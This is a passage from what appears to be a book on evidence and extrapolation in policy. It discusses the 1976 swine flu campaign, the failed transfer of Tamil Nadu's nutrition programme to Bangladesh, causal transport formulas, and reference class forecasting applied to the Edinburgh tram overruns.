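Neustadt and Fineberg think a public trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a stated size, would have served the country well even if the virus had returned. New York City's health officials took a similar approach. They drew up a plan, took the federal money and waited for signs of a pandemic. But a trigger works only if vaccination is fast. The campaign vaccinated 6.4 million people in its best week, and at that rate it would have needed 23 weeks to vaccinate 150 million. One sceptical state official said that in a real emergency his state could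 have vaccinated everyone it could reach within six weeks. People would certainly have been keener to be vaccinated if the disease had been spreading, but nobody knows how much faster the campaign would have gone.

Stephen Schoenbaum and colleagues came closest at the time to testing part of the method, by asking experts to estimate the chance and severity of an epidemic. Sencer and Millar report the study's main finding, that vaccination would give the best value if limited to people over 25. The estimates therefore supported a smaller programme rather than no programme.

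Donato's main evidence for the method as a whole is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies unusually carefully. This is weak support, because Neustadt and May wrote their book 24 years later and knew the crisis had ended well. The swine flu campaign cannot test the method either, because one of the method's questions came from that campaign.

A fairer test would give groups of officials the records of several past crises with the outcomes hidden, and ask only some groups to use the method. The feared disaster would have to have happened in some of those crises, because otherwise any method that encourages officials to wait would appear to work.

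## A nutrition programme moved from Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh

Officials who reason from an old war or epidemic seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, but a government that copies a social programme can find out by comparing areas with and without it. In the 1990s Bangladesh copied a nutrition programme that had appeared to work well in Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India, but the copy achieved little.

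### The evidence from Tamil Nadu

The Tamil Nadu programme ran from 1980 to 1989, partly funded by the World Bank. Its designers believed that most malnutrition in young children came from how families fed and cared for them. They set up about 9,000 village centres, each run by a local woman, where possible a poor woman whose own children were healthy. Once a month she weighed the children aged between six months and three years. If a child was severely underweight, or had gained too little for two to four months, she fed the child a supplement at the centre every day for at least three months. She also taught mothers about feeding, and they could see from the weighing how well they were doing.

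The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report, India, Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) uses records from a sample of these centres. From the programme's start in each area to 1990, the share of children who weighed less than 75% of the norm for their age fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, or 2.1 to 3.0 points a year.

Malnutrition was also falling elsewhere, and the evaluators had no proper comparison group, so they used a separate survey that covered districts with and without the programme. Malnutrition fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year in five programme districts and 0.7 points in three other districts, though one of those three improved faster than two of the programme districts. The evaluators also estimated that rising incomes alone would have reduced malnutrition by about 0.7 points a year. They concluded that nutrition programmes, especially this one,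 had caused between half and three-quarters of the improvement. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, counts the programme among the very few worldwide that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period.

### The copy in Bangladesh

In the early 1990s about two-thirds of young children in Bangladesh were underweight, and the World Bank proposed a programme modelled on Tamil Nadu's. The Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report, Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) describes how it chose this design. In 1985 a Bank study had called malnutrition in Bangladesh "essentially a poverty and rural employment generation problem". In the new proposal, the Bank argued that feeding habits mattered at least as much as poverty. British aid officials wanted to understand malnutrition in Bangladesh better before anyone designed a large programme, and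 the government suggested a smaller pilot. The Bank sent officials to see the Tamil Nadu programme and cut its plan from 70 sub-districts to 40. The charity Save the Children later accused the Bank of following a blueprint, and the Bank's evaluators saw good reasons to agree.

Work in the villages began in late 1996 and eventually reached 59 of the country's 480 sub-districts. As in Tamil Nadu, local women weighed young children every month, fed those who were growing badly and advised their mothers. They also fed malnourished pregnant women. The programme aimed to reduce severe malnutrition by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%, which was close to what Tamil Nadu had achieved.

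Over 90% of children were weighed at least sometimes, and the programme's own records showed severe malnutrition falling quickly. The World Bank's 2005 evaluation, *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, was less encouraging. It compared children in the programme areas with similar children elsewhere, drawn from a national survey. Halfway through the programme, those in the programme areas were better nourished by about a tenth of a standard deviation. By the end the difference was smaller and mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers calculated that the programme had reduced malnutrition by at most 5%.

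The results for pregnant women show why a comparison group matters. Women in the programme areas gained much more weight in pregnancy than before, as planned, but the increase was even larger elsewhere. The evaluators estimated that the programme added about one kilogram over six months of pregnancy, which would make a baby only about 20 grams heavier. Child nutrition improved across Bangladesh in these years, and *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* credits the programme with "a small role, if any".

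### Who controls the food

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie made the case well known in a 2012 book on evidence-based policy. They attribute the failure to how households worked. The programme taught mothers, which made sense if mothers decided what their children ate. In Bangladesh, men usually did the shopping and a mother-in-law often shared out the food, so a mother could learn what her child needed and still be unable to provide it.

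Survey figures in the World Bank evaluation support much of this. Only 17% of married women in households headed by men made the decisions about daily purchases, and only 10% of those who lived with a mother-in-law did. Two-thirds of women decided alone what to cook, but only 42% of those who lived with a mother-in-law did. The programme's planners had paid little attention to other household members. The World Bank found that the planning document mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each.

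Cartwright and Hardie call the conditions a cause needs to work its *support factors*. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen, and teaching a mother improves her child's diet only if she can change what the child eats. Anyone copying a programme therefore has to ask whether the new place has the support factors the programme relied on in the old one. In Bartha's terms these are critical factors, and the lack of one is a critical difference.

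Support factors are easy to overlook when a programme succeeds. If nearly all mothers in Tamil Nadu controlled their children's food, a study there could not show that the programme depended on this control, just as striking matches in ordinary air cannot show that they need oxygen.

### Other explanations for the failure

Control of the food was not the only support factor that Bangladesh lacked:

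| What the programme needed | What evaluators found in Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| The women it taught could decide what to buy | 17% of married women in households headed by men decided on daily purchases |
| Women had the time and money to follow the advice | 94% knew they should avoid hard work in pregnancy, but 53% did so |
| Malnourished children received the extra food | More than two-thirds of the eligible children received none |
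| The food added to what people already ate | About a third of the pregnant women shared theirs |

Researchers interviewed 150 people to find out why women did not follow advice they agreed with. The women said they could not afford to eat more in pregnancy and had too much work to rest. Some also said their families opposed their resting, which fits Cartwright and Hardie's explanation. But a woman who controls the household's food still cannot buy more without money, and the evaluators ranked lack of money and time as the main obstacles.

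Poor delivery would have weakened the programme even if every mother had controlled the food. Workers had to read growth charts to decide which children to feed, but when evaluators showed ten workers a set of charts, none recognised the child who was growing normally. Only a quarter of the children who joined the feeding scheme stayed for the full three months. In Tamil Nadu, children ate the supplement at the centre. In Bangladesh, about a quarter of the children and at least half of the women ate it at home, where others could share it or the family could cut back on other food.

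Cheaper rice probably mattered as well. Harvests grew quickly in the late 1990s, and the real price of rice fell by 14% between the early and late 1990s and by another 15% by 2002. Families everywhere could eat better, so the programme had less to add. This would explain why its effect shrank between the middle and the end. Household customs would explain it only if mothers had lost control of food within a few years. Another possible reason, which the evaluators mention, is that good work became harder to keep up as the programme aged and spread.

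A programme with many steps can fail without any single step failing badly. Suppose that helping a child takes five steps: the right person hears the advice, accepts it, can afford to follow it, has time to do so, and gives the food to the child who needs it. If each step works for 70% of families, independently of the others, all five work for only

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about one family in six. Putting the mothers' control of food right would then help some families but leave most of them where they were.

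Other projects in Bangladesh do not settle which obstacle mattered most. *Admissible evidence in the court of development evaluation* reports that a project run by the charity CARE reduced stunting (being too short for one's age) among children aged 6 to 24 months by about 4.5 percentage points a year. The project combined nutrition work with measures against poverty, bad sanitation and inequality between men and women. Its success is consistent with Cartwright and Hardie's account, but also with the view that poverty was the main obstacle, since the project addressed both poverty and inequality between men and women. MQSUN+'s *Impact Evaluation of the DFID Programme to Accelerate Improved Nutrition* reports that a British-funded programme in which community workers advised very poor families changed feeding habits only a little and did not improve children's growth.

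Part of the contrast between the two places may also come from how people measured the results. Across Bangladesh, the share of underweight children fell from 67% in the early 1990s to 48% in the early 2000s, or about 1.9 points a year, although the programme reached only an eighth of the sub-districts. By the same definition of underweight, the share in the Tamil Nadu programme areas fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points a year, for a narrower range of ages. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the Bangladesh programme look about as successful as the original. Tamil Nadu's programme districts improved faster than other districts nearby, so the programme there probably had a real effect, but nobody tested it as strictly as the Bangladesh programme.

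### The transport formula

If planners know that a support factor is common in one place and rare in another, they can adjust their forecast for it. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out the conditions under which such an adjustment is valid. In the simplest case, their *transport formula* is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here P refers to the source and P* to the target, and do(x) means that somebody carries out the policy x. The formula divides people into subgroups z, takes the probability of the outcome y within each subgroup of the source, and weights it by that subgroup's share of the target. The same calculation works for average gains:

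gain in the target = sum over subgroups of (gain in that subgroup of the source × its share of the target)

Suppose that a nutrition programme raises a child's score on some health scale by 10 points in households where the mother controls the food, and by nothing in other households. If mothers control the food in 80% of households in the source, the average gain there is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points

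If they do so in only 20% of households in the target, the forecast for the target is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points

A planner who simply carried over the average would have expected four times as much.

The forecast is right only if households of each kind respond in the same way in both places. Suppose half of the mothers who control the food in the target are too poor to buy anything better, a problem that no family in the source had. The average gain among mothers who control the food is then 5 points, and the gain across the target is 1 point. A planner who knew this could divide households by income as well as by control of the food. But five such factors, each either present or absent, produce 2⁵ = 32 subgroups, and the source study would need enough families in every subgroup that occurs in the target. If mothers in the source always controlled the food, a study there could not estimate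 the gain in households where they did not.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent these assumptions in a causal diagram, which shows what affects what and where the two places may differ. Given the diagram, planners can work out mathematically whether a formula exists and what it is. They cannot use the same mathematics to check the diagram, so planners who left husbands and mothers-in-law out of theirs would calculate the wrong forecast even if their arithmetic were correct.

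### When the policy changes the target

The simple formula also assumes that the mix of subgroups stays the same once the policy begins, but a large policy can change it. In the 1980s an experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes learned more. In 1996 California began to pay for smaller classes in the early years of school statewide. Schools had to find thousands of extra teachers at once, and many of those they hired were not fully qualified. The Tennessee experiment had needed few extra teachers, so it could not show what would happen when every school wanted them.

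An invented example shows how much this could matter. Take a school system in which 90% of classes have an experienced teacher. Pupils' average scores, measured from the lowest of the four groups, are:

| | Class of 30 | Class of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced teacher | 5 | 13 |
| New teacher | 0 | 2 |

A smaller class therefore adds 8 points with an experienced teacher and 2 with a new one. The transport formula, using the present mix of teachers, predicts a gain of

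0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 points

But a school system that cuts its classes from 30 to 20 needs 150 teachers for every 100 it had. If all the extra ones are new, only 90 out of 150, or 60%, are experienced. The average score rises from 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to

0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.6

which is a gain of 4.1 points, little more than half the forecast. Some pupils are even worse off, because they move from a large class with an experienced teacher, at 5 points, to a small class with a new one, at 2. A planner could calculate the right answer by using the mix of teachers after the change, but no survey carried out beforehand would contain that mix. She would have to predict it from what she knew about the number of trained teachers looking for work.

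### Learning about the target

Economists use a similar method of reweighting. The philosopher Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that it deals with only one of three ways populations can differ. They can have different shares of each subgroup, which reweighting corrects. The same factor can also differ in the strength or direction of its effect. For example, extra lessons might help pupils in one country but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Finally, a step that links the policy to its result in one population may be missing in the other.

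To rule out the second and third kinds of difference, planners need to know how the policy would work in the target, which can lead them into the extrapolator's circle. Toxicologists could avoid the circle by using comparative process tracing, but only because people had already eaten food contaminated with aflatoxin. Khosrowi points out that planners usually want to predict the effect of something nobody in the target has tried. His example is a scheme to give out mosquito nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has yet received a net, planners have no statistics on what people do with them.

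Khosrowi therefore thinks economists need qualitative evidence about the target, such as interviews, observation of daily life and the judgment of people who know the place. Villagers who would use a net for fishing may say so if someone asks them. He accepts that people may misjudge what they would do, or give the answer they think will get them free nets. Qualitative evidence will not give the size of the effect either, but it can support or undermine the assumptions a calculation depends on.

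The Bangladesh case supports him, with one qualification. An ordinary survey could record who does each household's shopping before any programme begins, so planners needed qualitative evidence mainly to learn that this was worth asking about. Women in the programme areas and the programme's field staff told evaluators that the advice should have reached other members of the family, and planners could have asked similar women before the programme began.

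Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that researchers should start with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would establish it, rather than start with a study and ask how far its result extends. Results from elsewhere may suggest the hypothesis or give it some support, but they are only one of several kinds of evidence.

One of his arguments is that extrapolation combines two uncertainties. Let q be the reliability of what researchers learn about the source, r the reliability of the step from source to target, and p the reliability of the best direct study of the target. Reiss holds that extrapolation is worthwhile only if

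q × r > p

If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, then q must be greater than 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82. This condition makes extrapolation look worse than it is, because a planner can combine evidence from both places. It is also hard to apply to a policy that has not been tried in the target, because there is nothing there to study directly. Reiss takes most of his examples from research on the causes of cancer, where people in the target have often already been exposed to the suspected cause.

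His advice about where to begin does not depend on that calculation, and it fits the Bangladesh case well. The Bank's 1985 study started from the target, asking why people in Bangladesh were malnourished, whereas the later planners started from a programme that had worked in Tamil Nadu and looked for support for it.

The planners did arrange for a direct test. The programme was to start in six sub-districts, and the World Bank had agreed that each expansion would draw on results from the earlier areas. But the Bank's evaluators found that the second group of sub-districts joined after one year instead of two, and that the third joined in the month the final draft of the midterm evaluation appeared. The Bank had decided on a national programme in 1998, before any thorough evaluation, and that programme was already running by the time the evaluators reported how little the first one had achieved.

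## Past projects as evidence about the cost of a new one: the Edinburgh trams

A city estimating the cost of a tram line can look at dozens of finished projects, whereas the World Bank's planners relied on one programme in Tamil Nadu and American health officials in 1976 relied on one vivid pandemic. None of the finished projects has to resemble the new line closely, because the forecast comes from how the whole group turned out.

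### Forecasting from a plan and from past results

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. *Singular* information is about the case itself, and *distributional* information is about the results of similar cases, like the base rates that are important in interpreting an animal test. For a new novel, the author and the plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional.

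When people plan a project, they tend to neglect how similar projects turned out. They think through the steps, and each one looks likely to go well. But a building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. As with the many steps of the Bangladesh nutrition programme, small chances of trouble add up to a large chance that something goes wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky called the habit of underestimating a project's time and cost the *planning fallacy*. They proposed asking how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call forecasting from the plan the *inside view* and forecasting from past results the *outside view*.

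Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman's own work. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, which expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own, much shorter, estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

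The outside view need not replace what a forecaster knows about the case. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. If he can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky give him a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1. His forecast should then lie six-tenths of the way from the average to his own estimate:

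4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

They offered this as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also pointed out that a change of units can make very different projects comparable. The cost of a tunnel is a poor guide to the cost of a tram line, but a planner can compare the percentages by which each went over budget.

### Flyvbjerg's uplifts

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into *reference class forecasting*. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, works out how far each one exceeded its budget after inflation, and puts the overruns in order. She can then read off how much to add to a new budget for any chance of staying within it. In a class of 46 rail projects, half overran by 40% or less and four-fifths by 57% or less. A new rail project therefore needs an extra 40% for a 50% chance of staying in budget,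 and 57% for an 80% chance. The British Department for Transport adopted these *uplifts* in 2004:

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail, including trams | 40% | 57% |

A government that pays for many projects can use the lower uplifts because savings on some projects offset overruns on others, but a city that pays for one tram line can't offset an overrun this way.

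Flyvbjerg leaves less room for judgment than Kahneman and Tversky did. He lets a planner use a smaller uplift only if she has evidence that her team estimates costs better than the teams in the reference class did. He later told a public inquiry that he had never come across a project where such a reduction proved justified.

He blames overruns on optimism and on planners who deliberately understate costs to win approval. If poor data were the cause, he argues, estimates would be too high as often as too low, and they would have improved over the decades. Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that another researcher, Peter Love, thinks this explanation is overplayed. The forecasts do not depend on which explanation is right, as long as whatever caused the past overruns is still at work. But the cause matters for what planners do next, because those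 who understate costs on purpose can respond to an uplift by lowering the estimate it applies to.

### The Edinburgh forecasts

Planners first used the uplifts on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, known as Line 2. Its promoter, a company owned by the city council, estimated a base cost of £255 million in 2004 and added 25% for risk and optimism, making about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead:

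£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million, for a 50% chance of staying in budget

£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million, for an 80% chance

Arup thought even these figures were probably low. The overruns in the class were measured from each government's decision to build, and Line 2 was at an earlier stage, when estimates are less reliable.

Nobody can check these forecasts, because the city built a different route. The company's business case of December 2007 covered a line from the airport to Newhaven, with a base cost of £449 million and no uplift for optimism. Instead, the company had listed the risks and asked its staff to estimate the chance and cost of each. It then simulated many combinations of these risks by computer and concluded that an allowance of 15% of the construction cost had a 90% chance of being enough. In the class of 46 rail projects, the allowance needed for the same 90% chance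 is 68%.

The company argued that its allowance was more cautious than official guidance required. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, checked this for the airport line and a planned branch combined. The guidance implied an allowance of £72.6 million, but the company had set aside £51.6 million.

| | £ million |
|---|---|
| Base estimate, December 2007 | 449 |
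| Company's budget, with its risk allowance | 498 |
| Base estimate with the 40% rail uplift | 629 |
| Base estimate with the 57% rail uplift | 705 |
| Reported cost of the line that opened in 2014 | 777 |
| Public inquiry's best estimate of the full cost | 836 |

The city therefore paid more than either uplifted figure, and the line stopped at York Place, short of Newhaven. Part of the gap arises because the uplifts leave out inflation, while the last two figures are in the prices of the time. According to The Independent, the inquiry's estimate also covers borrowing costs, compensation and outstanding claims. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after adjusting for inflation, so the 57% uplift would just have covered it. But the overrun would have been larger if the city had built the whole line.

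A cost forecast with an 80% chance of being high enough will still be too low one time in five, and the 80% figure doesn't show by how much. Among 63 light-rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's later data, 6% overran by 143% or more.

Bad luck was only part of Edinburgh's problem. The company had planned to finish the design and move the pipes and cables under the streets before the main contractors began, but by autumn 2007 it knew the design would be late. It then signed a contract that left it to pay for changes to the unfinished design, although its managers believed the contractors had taken on that risk. Moving the pipes and cables cost about £50 million more than planned, against an allowance of £11.5 million for extra costs. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* records that a risk manager did not think the allowance should cover contracts that failed to work as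 intended.

This shows why a list of risks tends to fall short. It contains only what the staff think of and consider their business, whereas the final costs of past projects reflect every kind of trouble, foreseen or not. But an uplift from the middle of a class allows only for the usual amount of trouble, and by December 2007 the company had evidence that its project was in more trouble than usual. Flyvbjerg recommends a higher uplift when there is evidence that a team is worse than its predecessors at estimating costs. The same reasoning applies to a late design, so the best forecast would have started with the uplift from the middle of the class and increased it.

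Even the ordinary uplift of 57% could have changed the decision, because it would have put the line's estimated cost £160 million above the £545 million available. When the city later planned the missing section to Newhaven, it commissioned a reference class forecast, and according to The Herald the business case included £50 million to allow for optimism.

### Which class the trams belonged to

A tram line is a rail project, a civil engineering project and a job that involves digging up streets. Planners and reviewers in Edinburgh drew on at least four classes:

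| Class | Finished projects | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| "Standard" civil engineering | 3 | An uplift of up to 44% |
| "Non-standard" civil engineering | 13 | An uplift of up to 66% |
| Light rail in Britain and Ireland | 7 | No overrun above 25% |
| Rail of all kinds | 46 | 40% or 57%, depending on the chance wanted |

In 2005 the company chose the "standard" civil engineering class, saying that the consultants who had drawn up the first two classes had advised it to. All three projects in that class were roads. The available money exceeded the base cost by 54% at the time, which was enough to cover an uplift of 44% but not one of 57% or 66%. A company risk manager told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". The company then cut the uplift from 44% to 24%, saying that it was managing its risks well, and had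 cut it to nothing by 2007.

A planner who picks the class of past projects after seeing each class's average can get almost any forecast she likes. Fixing the selection rule in advance, as in read-across, guards against this, but she still needs some other basis for choosing between a broad class and a narrow one.

Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off using books. A publisher could compare a new novel with all hardback novels, which are numerous but very different from one another, or with the same author's earlier books, which are similar but few. The new book's sales could easily fall outside the range of those few.

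The case for a broad class is that small samples are unreliable. Rail overruns have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 38 percentage points. The average of n projects typically misses the true average of its class by about 38/√n points, which is 14.5 for seven projects and 5.7 for 46. Suppose that tram lines really overrun by d points more or less than rail projects in general. The typical error of using all 46 rail projects to predict the average for trams is then

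√(5.7² + d²)

This is below 14.5 as long as d is less than about 13 points, so seven tram lines are a better guide than 46 rail projects only if trams differ from other railways by more than that. A small class may also include no very large overruns. If one project in five overruns by more than 57%, the chance that none of seven does so is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

The data on the seven light-rail schemes had another defect, because the company measured their overruns from the contract award price. Estimates have often risen by then, so the overruns looked smaller than those in the larger rail class, which were measured from the decision to build.

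Projects of different kinds overrun for different reasons, which is an argument for comparing a new project only with closely similar ones. The rail class includes high-speed and conventional railways as well as trams, and few of those railways require moving as many pipes and cables as a tram line down a city street. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reply that light rail is statistically similar to other rail, so using trams alone would discard useful information. Pooling them is a reasonable default, but with few tram lines to compare, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference.

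The test also depends on which part of the distribution matters. In the British table, the uplifts for rail and bridges differ by 17 percentage points at the 50% level but by only two at the 80% level. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget could therefore almost merge the two classes, but should keep them apart when aiming for 50%. The *Peer review of optimism bias research report* criticises a later update of the uplifts for comparing only the middle values of the classes, one characteristic at a time. It recommends comparing averages and considering several characteristics together.

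### Forecasting from the most similar case

Forecasters sometimes have no table of past results to draw on. When officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, they relied on a single comparison, with the British port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that the port had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

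Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tell this story to show how people settle on one convenient case. They tested a more disciplined method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over river water. Experts had to say which of three to six possible outcomes had occurred. Some experts just picked an outcome. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted the similarities and differences, rated each case from 0 to 10 and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast.

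| | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts using their own judgment | 32% |
| Experts who listed and rated past cases | 46% |
| Those who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Discussing the problem with other people did not help. The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, and chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 4% of the time. But two disputes account for three-quarters of the gain. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the river dispute and from 18% to 57% in a sports pay dispute. In the nurses' dispute, the experts who used their own judgment did better, by 73% to 57%.

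Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two groups at random, and they counted experts who could think of no similar case as using their own judgment. Counting them this way did not make the method look better, because those experts were slightly more accurate than the rest of their group. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because someone with direct experience of a similar conflict may predict well simply by understanding such conflicts, whether or not she lists similar cases.

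Past cases were not the best guide available, either. In Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, students who played the parties to eight conflicts reached the actual outcome 62% of the time, while specialists in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, predicted it 31% of the time. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts' high-confidence forecasts were right less often (28%) than their low-confidence ones (41%).

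The method also does not solve the problem of choosing cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the global warming alarm movement, searching for past alarms to compare it with. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the approach but, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), called the execution "disturbingly flawed". One difficulty is that anyone who calls a warning an "alarm" has already chosen its class, and has left out warnings that people remember as discoveries.

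### Whether the outside view has improved forecasts

In a 1994 experiment that Green and Armstrong describe, 123 people estimated how long they would need for a computer assignment. Those who had first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, and about twice as many of them finished by the time they had predicted. But a railway is very different from a short task that the forecaster controls.

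Most early tests of the method in construction applied it to finished projects to see how it would have done. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, objects that these projects had already won approval and funding, so the tests cannot show what happens when planners know an uplift is coming. Park instead compared the real budgets of 107 large projects in Britain and the United States. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the government required the method to 5% afterwards. British projects beat their target rate for finishing within budget by 12%, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell 17% short.

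These results are encouraging, but the 38% figure comes from an earlier Treasury study, because the government had not kept records of the older projects. The Treasury asked for better risk management at the same time, which may have helped. Adding money to a budget also automatically reduces the overrun. If projects still cost 38% more than their base estimates, adding 31% to every budget would cut the average overrun to about 5% (1.38/1.31 ≈ 1.05), even if nobody had become better at predicting which projects would go wrong. That would still help a treasury plan its spending. To show that the choice of class improves the estimates, researchers would have to compare the uplifts with a single percentage applied to every type of project.

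A larger budget can also raise the final cost, since builders tend to spend what is available. Flyvbjerg acknowledges this danger and recommends contracts that reward contractors for finishing below budget.

Reference classes also change over time. When Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail data with a larger, more recent set, modest overruns were smaller in the newer data and severe ones were larger. If the newer data are the better guide, a rail project that added 57% to its cost estimate in 2004 had more than the intended one-in-five chance of exceeding its budget.
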